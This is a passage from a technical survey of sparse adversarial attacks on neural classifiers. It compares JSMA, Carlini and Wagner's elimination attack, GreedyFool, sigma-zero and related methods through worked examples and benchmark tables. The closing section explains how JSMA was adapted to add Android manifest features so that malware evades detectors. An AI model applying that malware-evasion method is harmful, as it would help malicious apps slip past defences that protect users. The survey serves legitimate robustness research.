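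Carlini and Wagner write the rule as $\arg\min_i g_i \cdot \delta_i$, but their explanation shows that they want to freeze the least useful pixel. Implemented literally, the rule would freeze the most useful one, because a helpful change lowers $f$ and so makes the product negative. The gradient also vanishes once the target leads, because $f$ is then flat at zero. A working program has to use the gap between the logits without cutting it off at zero, or require the target to lead by a small margin.

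A simpler rule would ignore slopes and freeze the pixel that moved least. Carlini and Wagner tried this and found that it changed 1.5 times as many pixels. The difference probably comes from saturated pixels, which have reached black or white. At an exact minimum of the $L_2$ problem, each unsaturated pixel has moved in proportion to its slope, so both rules rank these pixels in the same order. But as the allowed set shrinks, the remaining pixels have to move further, and more of them saturate. Black pixels that have turned white have all moved by exactly 1, so they can only be ranked by their slopes.

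The attack also needs a value for $c$. If $c$ is too small, the optimiser barely changes the image, and if it's too large, the optimiser does little to keep the distance small. Carlini and Wagner start at $10^{-4}$ and double $c$ after each failure until the attack succeeds or $c$ passes a limit such as $10^{10}$. With that limit, a round tries at most 47 values of $c$.

Each round starts from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. Freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little, so this "warm start" greatly reduces the number of optimisation steps.

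Even so, freezing one pixel per round would take about 768 rounds for a digit that ends with 16 changed pixels, and about 89,000 for a 299×299 photograph. That is hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's statement that none of their attacks takes more than a few minutes per image. They write in their overview that each round freezes "some pixels", so their program may freeze several at once.

### Why elimination can miss the smallest set

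A greedy search that removes pixels can avoid a mistake made by one that adds them. In the first section's example, the target needs 6 points. Pixel A gains 3, and B and C gain 2 each alone but 6 together. A search that adds pixels picks A first and ends up changing all three. A search that removes pixels starts with all three changed, for a total gain of 9. Dropping A loses 3 points, while dropping B or C loses 4, because the other then gains only 2. The search therefore drops A and ends with B and C, the smallest set that reaches 6 points.

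However, the search can keep more pixels than necessary when their effects overlap. Suppose changing pixel D alone gains the necessary 6 points, and so does changing E and F together, although each of those gains only 2 alone. Changing all three gains 7. Dropping D then reduces the gain by 1 point, while dropping E or F reduces it by 1.5. The search therefore drops D and must keep both E and F, even though D alone would have been enough.

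Carlini and Wagner therefore call their result "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". It may not even be minimal, because the search stops the first time the $L_2$ attack fails, without checking whether it could have frozen a different pixel, and the $L_2$ attack can miss a solution that exists.

### Comparison with JSMA

Carlini and Wagner ran both attacks on undistilled networks with no limit on the number of changes. These are the averages for a randomly chosen target class:

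| Images | Elimination attack | JSMA, logits | JSMA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 58 | 110 |

Every attempt in the table succeeded. JSMA's probability version changed more pixels than the elimination attack, from twice as many on the easiest targets for digits to ten times as many on the hardest targets for CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 figures may partly reflect how Carlini and Wagner counted. They evaluated JSMA under both conventions for colour images but don't say which one their table uses. If the 58 changes are to individual channels, they could lie in as few as 20 pixels, which is still more than 13. This ambiguity doesn't affect the MNIST comparison, because MNIST images are greyscale.

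These results don't show how much of the advantage comes from removing pixels instead of adding them, because the attacks also differ in other ways. The elimination attack can brighten some pixels while darkening others, choose each pixel's exact value and revise all the values in every round. JSMA, as Carlini and Wagner ran it, only brightens pixels and never revises a value. Unlike $f$, it also doesn't focus on the highest-scoring class other than the target.

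On ImageNet, where JSMA's pair search was too large to run, the elimination attack changed 48 pixels on average when untargeted, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class. Each photograph has 89,401 pixels, so 410 is about 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for the 16 pixels changed in a digit image.

When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA from a black image, some of the results looked like the target digit. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attack, and none of the ten results was recognisable. JSMA may therefore have produced recognisable digits partly because it made more changes than it needed to get the target classification.

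### How much slower it is

Carlini and Wagner report that the elimination attack is 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA. On CIFAR-10, Combey and colleagues found it 54 times slower than their weighted and Taylor versions of JSMA. Attacking one image with all nine wrong classes as targets took about an hour and a half with the elimination attack and 100 seconds with either of their versions, or 25 seconds when they ran those in batches. They also say that Carlini and Wagner reported a factor of 20, which doesn't match the 2 to 10 in Carlini and Wagner's paper.

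The disagreement is even larger than it looks. Carlini and Wagner had made the CleverHans version of JSMA 50 times faster, so their elimination attack should have been 5 to 25 times faster than the original CleverHans version. Combey and colleagues' attacks, built on CleverHans, took about 11 seconds per target, within the range Xu and colleagues measured for CleverHans on CIFAR-10. The elimination attack took ten minutes per target, longer than the "few minutes" that Carlini and Wagner give as an upper limit. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from how the two groups ran the elimination attack, perhaps from its settings or the network they attacked.

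The elimination attack takes longer than the Taylor attack but changes fewer features. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the elimination attack failed once in 900 attempts and changed 25 features on average. The Taylor attack, on a larger set of test images, failed 3% of the time and changed an average of 37.5. The elimination attack therefore gives a tighter bound on how few changes can fool a network.

### Adding pixels by slope and visibility, then dropping some

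Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, combine both directions in one attack. In the first stage, the attack adds pixels until it succeeds:

1. Compute the slope of the margin, the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, with respect to each pixel.
2. Multiply each slope by a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower where people would notice a change more easily.
3. Add the pixel with the largest product to the chosen set.
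4. Move all the chosen pixels, including those from earlier rounds, to lower the margin, moving those with steeper slopes further.
5. Stop if the network's answer has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1.

When each pixel can change only slightly, the attack adds more pixels per round to save time. The targeted version replaces the margin with the amount by which the target class's score trails the highest score among the other classes.

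The weights come from a neural network that places random noise in an image. A second network learns to tell the noisy images from clean ones, and the first learns to place the noise where the second won't detect it. The attack excludes the 30% of pixels where changes are most visible, gives full weight to the 25% where they are least visible, and varies the weights gradually in between.

In the second stage, the attack restores the original value of the pixel it changed least. It then tests whether the remaining changes, rescaled to a range of sizes, still fool the network. If any size works, it drops the pixel and keeps the smallest size that works. If none does, it marks the pixel as necessary and tries the pixel with the next smallest change. This stage needs no gradients, and the attack can test all the sizes in one batch.

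Testing the smallest change first resembles the simpler rule that led Carlini and Wagner's attack to change 1.5 times as many pixels. A poor order should do less harm here, because a failed removal doesn't end the search. But the attack never retests a pixel it has marked as necessary.

### What each stage contributes

Dong and colleagues tested their attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using an Inception v3 network, and compared it with *SparseFool*'s attack. Both fooled the network on every image. The table shows how many pixels they changed when each channel, on a scale from 0 to 255, could move by at most 255, 100 or 10:

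| Largest change per channel | Dong and colleagues, median | Dong and colleagues, mean | *SparseFool*, median | *SparseFool*, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 62.1 | 80.5 | 147.6 |
| 100 | 41 | 89.3 | 94 | 172.2 |
| 10 | 222.5 | 552.1 | 615 | 1,061.7 |

Dong and colleagues say their attack needs only a third as many pixels as *SparseFool*. This is roughly true of the medians at limits of 255 and 10, but *SparseFool*'s means are just 1.9 to 2.4 times those of the new attack. The new attack's means are more than twice its medians, so a minority of photographs needed far more changes than the rest.

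*SparseFool* can't target a chosen class, so Dong and colleagues compared their targeted attack with PGD$_0$, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019). PGD$_0$ takes gradient steps on the image, then restricts the changes to a preset number of pixels. With 200 pixels, their attack reached the target class on 15.5% of photographs, compared with 5.6% for PGD$_0$. With 1,000 pixels, the figures were 84.9% and 64.2%.

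Dong and colleagues didn't compare their attack with Carlini and Wagner's elimination attack, which may need fewer changes on ImageNet. They report success rates for five budgets from 200 to 4,000 pixels. Those rates imply an average of at least 470 pixels for a targeted attack, while Carlini and Wagner's average was 410. For untargeted attacks, the corresponding figures are 62 and 48. Both groups attacked Inception v3, but they used different images and may have chosen targets differently. The visibility weights also put Dong and colleagues' attack at a disadvantage when attacks are compared by the number of pixels changed.

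They did include JSMA on CIFAR-10. In an untargeted attack, JSMA changed 18.5 pixels on average and took 1.19 seconds per image, compared with 6.0 pixels and 0.11 seconds for their attack. On ImageNet, their attack took 5.3 seconds per image.

Dong and colleagues ran the attack at the limit of 10 with and without the dropping stage and the visibility weights to see what each part adds. They also trained a classifier to tell altered photographs from clean ones, where an accuracy of 50% would be no better than random guessing.

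| Parts used | Mean pixels changed | Median pixels changed | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 537.1 | 188 | 75.7% |
| Adding and dropping | 426.8 | 161 | 75.4% |
| Adding with visibility weights | 607.2 | 243.5 | 68.5% |
| All three | 552.1 | 222.5 | 67.9% |

The dropping stage reduces the mean number of changed pixels by 21% without the weights and by 9% with them, so the first stage does leave some unnecessary pixels. But most of the improvement over *SparseFool* comes from choosing better pixels to add, since even without dropping, the attack changes about half as many pixels as *SparseFool*.

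The weights make changes harder to detect but require more of them. They help much less when pixels can change across their full range, where the classifier still recognised 94% of images correctly. Dong and colleagues skip the dropping stage when they want adversarial examples that transfer to other networks. The attack then keeps adding pixels until the wrong class leads by a set margin, which dropping pixels would reduce.

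### Building each set afresh

A search that never commits to pixels has less need to drop them. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* also presents a black-box attack, which doesn't use gradients. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, the attack starts by generating altered versions of each pixel. It then tries combinations, allowing one changed pixel at first and raising the limit step by step to a maximum, and stops when the label changes. In the D, E and F example, an attack that tries single pixels first would find D before it considered any pairs. The attack needs many queries because it has to run the network on the candidates instead of ranking them with one gradient.

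### Returning to a pixel without restoring it

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reconsiders the colour of each pixel but not whether to change the pixel. It sorts the pixels by the size of their gradients on a substitute network, or on the real network if the attacker has access to it, and visits them in that order. At each pixel it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the red, green and blue channels by the full allowed amount, and it keeps the best one only if the margin on the real network falls.

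After visiting every pixel, the attack starts again from the top of the list and can give a pixel a new colour. But the original colour isn't among the eight candidates, so the number of changed pixels never falls. Also testing the original colour would take one more query per visit and let the attack undo changes that had become harmful.

The attack often runs out of queries before it can revisit a pixel. Wang and colleagues set a limit of 20,000 queries, which allows more than two passes over a CIFAR-10 image at 8,192 queries per pass, but covers only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 photograph.

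Only a full pass that changes nothing guarantees that no change to a single pixel can reduce the margin further. Wang and colleagues claim that one full pass is enough, but the best colour for the first pixel can change after the attack alters the others.

With no limit on how much a pixel could change, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image after an average of 318 queries, enough to visit about 40 pixels. BruSLe, a rival black-box attack, succeeded on 98.7% of images with 10 pixels. The new attack may leave some pixels it visits unchanged, but these figures give little evidence that it changes fewer pixels than BruSLe.

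### Swapping pixels within a fixed budget

The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* starts by setting $k$ randomly chosen pixels to random colours. Each step restores some of the changed pixels and changes the same number of new ones, so the total stays at $k$. At first it swaps about 80% of the pixels at a time, and later only one or two. It keeps a swap only if the margin falls, and it doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap, unless it runs out of other candidates.

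The attack decides which pixels to restore using the same product of slope and change as Carlini and Wagner. It picks these pixels at random, with a strong preference for those that seem to contribute least. It also picks new pixels at random, favouring those with the largest predicted gain, but this preference is weaker because that ranking is less reliable.

The paper's measurements support this difference. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals but at most 0.12 for additions. This is good evidence for Carlini and Wagner's selection rule on those networks. But the rule isn't always reliable. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained specifically against sparse attacks, both correlations were negative, so the pixels that seemed least useful tended to matter more.

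Testing each swap on the real network protects the attack from such errors. When the researchers made the attack accept every swap, its failure rate rose by 9 to 29 percentage points, depending on the network.

Swapping can correct the poor selections in both earlier examples. With a budget of two pixels, a search that starts with A and B gains 5 points, and replacing A with C raises the gain to 6. With a budget of one, it can replace E with D. But each run tests only one budget, $k$ pixels. To find the smallest number of pixels, an attacker has to repeat the search with different budgets, and a failure at one budget doesn't prove that no solution of that size exists.

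The paper also ran Wang and colleagues' attack at the same budgets. At 50 pixels, an ordinary ImageNet network still classified 42.2% of the images correctly after that attack, compared with 3.3% after the swapping attack. Much of this gap may come from the swapping attack's ability to drop pixels it has already chosen, which Wang and colleagues' attack can't do. Their attack also visits pixels in a fixed order, because its pseudocode recalculates the order at intervals but always from the original image.

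## How close greedy selection comes to the smallest change

Greedy selection finds the smallest possible change on one simple kind of classifier, but it isn't guaranteed to do so on real networks. Later attacks have found much smaller changes than greedy selection did on the same networks.

### When sorting finds the smallest set

Take a classifier with two classes whose logits are weighted sums of the features. The target's lead over the current class is then also a weighted sum, $w \cdot x + b$, which is negative until the attack succeeds. If each feature must stay between 0 and 1, the most that feature $i$ can add to the lead is

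$$r_i = \max\big(w_i(1-x_i),\; -w_i x_i\big)$$

This is the size of the feature's weight times the room it has left in the helpful direction. The attacker sorts the features by $r_i$ and changes them from the top until the lead turns positive. Suppose the target trails by 2.8:

| Feature | Starting value | Weight | Room in the helpful direction | Gain $r_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
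| 2 | 0 | +2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raising feature 2 and lowering feature 3 gains 3.5, which is enough. No single feature gains more than 2, so two changes is the minimum. The same argument works for any number of features, because no set of $k$ features can gain more than the $k$ largest gains combined.

An attacker who sorts by weight size alone starts with feature 1, which can barely rise, and needs three changes. An attacker who can only raise features also needs three. The original JSMA has both limitations, and its logit score adds a third because it multiplies two effects that the linear rule would add. Taylor JSMA, a version by Combey and colleagues, multiplies each slope by the remaining room. In this example, it gives the right order for raising features if it uses probabilities and changes one feature at a time.

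### Several rivals at once

An untargeted attack on a linear classifier with more than two classes is still easy, because the attacker only needs one rival class to score higher than the true class. They can sort the features once for each rival and keep the smallest set of features that succeeds.

A targeted attack is harder because the target must beat every rival at once, and a feature that helps against one may do nothing against another. Suppose the target trails six rivals by 1 each. Every feature raises the target by 0.1, and also lowers some of the rivals by 1:

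| Feature | Rivals it lowers | JSMA's logit score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 0.3 |

Changing features B and C is enough to put the target class ahead of all six rivals. JSMA's single-feature search picks A first, then still needs B to overtake rival 3 and C to overtake rival 6, so it changes three features. Pair search also selects A in its first step, because A paired with either B or C scores 1.4, while B and C together score 1.2.

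This is an instance of set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the rivals are the items and the features are the sets. Any set-cover problem can be turned into a linear classifier this way, so a method that always found the smallest targeted change would also solve set cover, which is NP-hard. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) also calls finding a minimum $L_0$ change NP-hard, but it cites a 1997 paper on greedy approximation rather than a result about classifiers.

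With nine rival classes, a computer can solve a set-cover problem like this one exactly, because the difficulty of set cover comes from having many classes. But if the features' effects can be any size, the problem is NP-hard even with two rivals, because their logits can be arranged so that $k$ features succeed only if their effects add up to exactly a given total.

Greedy search for set cover still has a guarantee. If it always picks the feature that beats the most remaining rivals, it needs at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ times the minimum number of features for $n$ rivals. That factor is about 2.8 for nine rivals and 7.5 for 999. The guarantee doesn't apply to JSMA's logit score, because the score keeps rewarding features that lower the logits of rivals the target has already overtaken.

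### Features that work only together

In a nonlinear network, greedy selection can do badly even with two classes. Suppose the network contains a hidden neuron that computes $h = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Like the AND network in the first section, it responds only when both inputs are high. The target's lead is

$$10h + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_6 + x_7 - 4.5$$

and all seven features start at 0. Raising $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 1 sets $h$ to 1 and gives the target a lead of 5.5, so two changes are enough. But the derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both zero at the start. A greedy attacker sees no benefit in either and raises the other five features instead.

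Adding more features like $x_3$ and increasing the target's deficit, up to just under 10, would make the greedy result even worse. With larger weights on $h$, there is no limit to how bad the ratio can get. Scoring pairs wouldn't help, because the two zero derivatives add up to zero. Testing each pair on the network would find the combination, but it would take 21 runs here and 306,936 for a digit image. An elimination search would also find it, since dropping either $x_1$ or $x_2$ loses 10 points.

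### Diminishing returns

Greedy selection has a guarantee on some functions that aren't weighted sums. Let $f(S)$ be the amount by which changing the features in a set $S$ improves the target's lead. The function is submodular if a feature never helps more when added to a larger set. That is, for any set $S$ contained in a set $T$, and any feature $i$ outside $T$,

$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)$$

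The neuron $h$ breaks this rule, because changing $x_2$ gains nothing alone but 10 points after $x_1$ has changed.

If $f$ is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when a feature is added, then $k$ greedy choices achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best improvement that any $k$ features could give. At any point in the search, adding the whole best set of $k$ features to the greedy set would close the remaining gap in $f$ between them. Because returns diminish, at least one of those $k$ features must close at least $1/k$ of that gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ choices, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the initial gap remains, which is less than $1/e$.

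The guarantee for greedy selection bounds the improvement from a fixed number of changes, so it is less informative about the smallest number needed. If the best ten pixels close a gap of 6 points, ten greedy choices are certain to close only 3.9 points. The attacker needs 44 greedy choices to be certain of closing 99% of the gap.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied this theory to text in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. Their attack replaces words and sentences with paraphrases. They proved that the attack's objective is submodular for some neural text classifiers under simplifying assumptions, which gives greedy search the 63% guarantee. They also used the classifier's gradient to guide the search.

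Ordinary image networks don't meet the conditions, because their layers can contain neurons like $h$ and changing one more pixel can make the target class less likely. The guarantee also requires the attacker to pick the feature with the largest actual gain, but JSMA estimates the gains from derivatives.

Measurements in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* suggest that these gradient estimates may be a bigger problem than interactions between pixels. The researchers stopped their attack partway through and measured the real effects of adding one pixel, dropping another, and doing both at once. The sum of the two separate effects had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of doing both, so the pixels behaved almost independently. But the gain the gradient predicted from adding a pixel had a correlation of at most 0.28 with the real gain.

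The near-independence applies only to swaps of two pixels, and small interactions could add up over dozens of changes. But it suggests that a greedy search could do well if it tested pixels on the network instead of relying on their derivatives. The paper makes this point with a simplified model in which effects add exactly. In one example, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful and the attacker may change 20, of which ten must be helpful. A search that swaps random pixels and keeps only improvements succeeds after about 300 steps on average. A search that accepts every step, using gradients that carry no information, would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps.

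### Testing JSMA's score inside other attacks

Comparing complete attacks doesn't show which part of JSMA limits its performance. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues split well-known attacks into components and recombined them. Each attack has a loss function, a saliency map, a distance measure and an optimiser. It may also start from a random point, use a change of variables that keeps pixels within range, or both. Four losses, three saliency maps, three distance measures, four optimisers and the two optional components give 576 combinations, including eight known attacks.

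One of the three maps is based on JSMA's. Sheatsley and colleagues changed it so that it needs no target and works in both directions. For the true class $y$ it becomes

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_i} \text{ and } \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq y} \dfrac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} \text{ have the same sign} \\[2ex] \left|\dfrac{\partial f_y}{\partial x_i}\right| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq y} \dfrac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

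where $f$ is the network's output. The attack changes the feature with the largest score, ignoring the sign, and uses the sign as the direction. This is closer to Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted attack than to the original JSMA. The second map comes from DeepFool, an attack that compares the true class with only the rival whose decision boundary appears nearest. The third option uses no map and follows the gradient of the loss directly.

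The MNIST experiment ran each attack for up to 1,000 steps and measured how much of the $L_0$ budget it needed to push the network's accuracy below 1%. Only 34% of the 192 $L_0$ attacks reached that threshold. JSMA needed a budget of 0.17, the best attack 0.10 and the worst successful one 0.77. If these figures are shares of the pixels, JSMA needed about 133 pixels and the best attack about 78. These counts are much higher than JSMA's usual averages because the hardest images determine when accuracy falls below 1%.

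JSMA ranked 30th in the paper's table and 32nd in its text. Sheatsley and colleagues write that it was "held back by its saliency map", because replacing the map with DeepFool's, or using none, almost always gave a better attack. This fits the earlier evidence that the sum over all rivals is the weak part of the score, since DeepFool's map uses only one rival.

Contrary to its earlier ranking, the same paper later advises that JSMA's map is likely to do better than DeepFool's for $L_0$ attacks on MNIST. The ranking uses the budget needed to fool the network on nearly every image, while the later comparison uses the area between an attack's accuracy curve and the best curve that all the attacks achieve together. JSMA's map could therefore do well on most images and badly on the hardest ones, though the paper doesn't test this.

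The results also vary with the dataset and how the network was trained. On Fashion-MNIST, DeepFool's map beat JSMA's in 66% of comparisons. On CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, using no map beat using JSMA's in 79% of comparisons, compared with about half on ordinary networks. These percentages combine attacks and budgets for all three distances, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks that change few features.

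### Greedy and non-greedy attacks on the same networks

Among recent attacks that minimise $L_0$, *σ-zero* has some of the best published results. It replaces the count of changed features with a smooth function that gradient descent can use:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A feature that has moved by 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count, while one that has moved by 0.01 adds 0.09. Each step changes the features to lower both the sum and the true class's lead over its nearest rival. The attack then resets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold when the image fools the network and lowers it otherwise. A reset feature can change again later, so the attack's early choices aren't final.

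The resetting is essential for keeping the number of changed features small. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 features, but without the resetting it changed 3,070.

Cinà and colleagues didn't include JSMA in their main comparisons. The closest to a greedy attack was the Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA), which adds random noise to a growing set of selected features until the network makes a mistake. They also tested PDPGD (Matyasko and Chau, 2021), which treats the problem as a game in which one player tries to keep the change small and the other raises the penalty for failing to fool the network. Another attack, BBadv, starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

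All four attacks were untargeted, ran on the same networks for at most 1,000 iterations and counted each colour channel separately. These are the median numbers of changed features:

| Network | VFGA | PDPGD | BBadv | *σ-zero* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, robust network 1 | 27 | 38 | 19 | 16 |
| MNIST, robust network 2 | 57 | 42 | 89 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against $L_\infty$ | 24 | 63 | 16 | 11 |
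| CIFAR-10, trained against $L_2$ | 34 | 55 | 17 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against $L_1$, network 1 | 51 | 75 | 34 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against $L_1$, network 2 | 28 | 66 | 22 | 20 |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | 14 | not run | 7 | 5 |

VFGA changes between 1.4 and 6.3 times as many features as *σ-zero* on these networks, perhaps partly because it stops early. On the first MNIST network, VFGA used about 770 forward and backward passes per image, against 2,000 for *σ-zero*, and took a sixth of the time. On ImageNet, VFGA was no faster than *σ-zero* and needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory.

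But a greedy search can do better than a continuous one. VFGA needed fewer changes than PDPGD on five of the six networks where both ran. The number of changes also depends on the details of the optimiser. In *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems*, the solvers that changed about 11 and 29 pixels used the same penalty method and differed only in how they solved each inner step.

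The 16 features in the first row aren't directly comparable to the 17.6 that Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted JSMA changed on MNIST, because 16 is a median on a network trained to resist attacks and 17.6 is an average on an ordinary network. Only a test of both attacks on the same network could show whether JSMA is nearly as good. For now, the closest comparison is still Carlini and Wagner's from 2016, in which JSMA changed about three times as many pixels on MNIST as their elimination attack.

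Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, built a benchmark to make such comparisons fair. It gives every attack the same networks and the same maximum number of forward and backward passes, and keeps the best adversarial example found along the way. It then combines all the attacks into one by taking the smallest change that any of them found for each image. An attack's score is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

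where $\rho$ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the combined attack fools the network every time, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the accuracy curves of the attack and the combined attack. If accuracy starts at 90%, $\varepsilon_0$ is 100 features, and the two areas are 34 and 20, the score is 56/70, or 0.8.

The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and the researchers found five programming errors. *σ-zero* reports that its attack comes very close to the combined attack in this benchmark, although the two papers share several authors. A score of 1 would still not prove that an attack finds the smallest change, because all the attacks could miss it. Proving that would require a lower bound, such as a guarantee that changing fewer than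 a certain number of features cannot fool the network.

### When the budget counts pixels

Researchers who test defences often fix the number of pixels an attacker may change, then measure how many images the network still classifies correctly. A standard test is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines three attacks and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. Two are versions of Sparse-PGD, which gives every pixel a score for whether to change it and uses gradient steps to update both the scores and the colours. The third is Sparse-RS, a random search that doesn't use gradients.

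The ranking of attacks can reverse when the budget counts pixels instead of individual colour channels. With channel budgets, *σ-zero* beat Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons in its own paper. With pixel budgets, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that *σ-zero* and PGD$_0$ left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 images unbroken as sparse-AutoAttack. The latter paper notes that *σ-zero* is designed to minimise the size of the change rather than succeed within a fixed budget. Counting pixels may also put *σ-zero* at a disadvantage, because its smooth function does not favour changing three channels of one pixel over changing three channels spread across different pixels.

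The paper's own attack, which swaps pixels within a fixed budget, was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 settings, and significantly stronger in eight. It used at most 30,000 forward-pass equivalents per image, compared with up to 70,000 for the combined test.

This attack accepts changes greedily, keeping a swap only if it improves the real loss, but its choice of new pixels to try isn't greedy. When the researchers made it follow the gradient's ranking of new pixels more strictly, its failure rate rose from 7.4% to 13.0% on one of the two ImageNet networks they used for tuning and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other. The strict version kept proposing the same few top-ranked pixels. JSMA, by contrast, always takes the top of the ranking and never tests whether the change helped.

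Sparse-PGD also accepts every step and has a similar weakness. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks, it failed on 75% to 84% of images, while Sparse-RS failed on 35% to 61%. Ranking pixels by gradient on those networks was worse than ranking them at random.

### Where JSMA still appears

Recent papers on sparse attacks mostly cite JSMA as an early method without comparing against it, although *FastJSMA* used it as a baseline in 2025. Defence papers have also moved to newer attacks. For example, *USAD* (2026), which detects adversarial images statistically, uses Sparse-PGD for its $L_0$ tests, with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels.

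JSMA is also used in defence. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes an earlier detector, "attack as defence", which attacks each incoming image and counts how many steps it takes to change the label. An adversarial example usually lies close to a decision boundary, so its label should change in fewer steps than a normal image's. JSMA is one of three attacks the detector can use. The detector needs only a consistent difference in the number of steps between adversarial and normal images, so JSMA can be useful here even when it changes more features than necessary.

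## Adding yes/no features to evade malware classifiers

When Papernot and colleagues introduced JSMA, they expected attacks that change few features to work well on malware, but they tested theirs only on images of digits. The next year, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted the attack to Android apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. Their version adds features to a malicious app's description one at a time, stopping when a neural network classifies the app as harmless or after 20 additions. It succeeded on 35% to 84% of the malware, depending on the network.

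### An app as a list of yes/no properties

The experiments used DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, introduced it along with a detector of the same name. Their program examines an app without running it and lists the properties it finds, such as a request for permission to send text messages. Every property found anywhere in the collection becomes a feature, coded as 1 or 0, which gives each app a vector of 545,333 features in eight groups:

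| Feature group | Source | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware the app requests | manifest | 4,500 |
| Permissions it requests | manifest | 3,800 |
| Names of its components | manifest | 219,000 |
| System messages it listens for (intents) | manifest | 6,400 |
| Calls to restricted system functions | code | 730 |
| Permissions it actually uses | code | 70 |
| Calls to suspicious system functions | code | 320 |
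| Network addresses | code | 310,000 |

Every Android app has a manifest, a file that lists its components and the permissions it requests. A malicious app has only 62 of the features on average, so almost every entry in its vector is 0.

The original detector is a linear support vector machine. It adds up the learned weights of the features present in an app and flags the app if the total exceeds a threshold. It detected 94% of the malware while raising false alarms on 1% of benign apps.

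Greedy selection finds the fewest additions needed to evade this detector, as it does for any two-class linear classifier. Suppose a malicious app scores 2.5 above the threshold, and the attacker can add features with weights of −1.2, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.4. Adding the three negative ones in that order lowers that margin to 1.3, then 0.4, then −0.2, and the app is classified as benign.

Yes/no features are also simpler to rank than pixels, because every absent feature can change by exactly 1, whereas some pixels can change more than others. On a neural network, though, the derivative only estimates the effect of adding a feature. Grosse and colleagues see this as a difficulty that image attacks avoid by changing pixels in small steps, but the original JSMA also changed pixels by their full range.

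### One derivative is enough

A malware detector has two classes, benign (0) and malicious (1). The attack uses probabilities, so ranking by saliency score again reduces to ranking by the target class's derivative, and here the target is the benign class. The attacker adds the absent feature with the largest positive derivative:

$$i = \arg\max_{j \in I,\; x_j = 0} \frac{\partial F_0(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

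Here $I$ is the set of features the attacker may add. With two classes, the earlier formula for this derivative in terms of the logits becomes

$$\frac{\partial F_0}{\partial x_j} = F_0 F_1 \left( \frac{\partial Z_0}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial Z_1}{\partial x_j} \right)$$

The factor $F_0F_1$ is the same for every feature, so the attack ranks features by how fast each one increases the benign logit relative to the malicious logit. There are no other classes to distort the score, so the equal-weighting problem that affected JSMA on digits does not arise.

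The attack also doesn't need to search pairs of features, and 545,333 features form about 149 billion pairs. It uses one backward pass per added feature, so a limit of 20 additions means at most 20 passes.

The attack stops when it reaches the limit, when the network outputs "benign", or when no permitted addition has a positive derivative. For the last condition, the printed pseudocode checks whether the chosen feature's position in the list is positive, but it should presumably check the derivative.

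Grosse and colleagues only add features, because removing one could break the app. They also use only manifest features, since a new manifest entry takes one line and, they argue, doesn't interfere with the rest of the app. This leaves 233,727 features, or 43% of the total. These restrictions don't establish that every altered vector corresponds to a working app.

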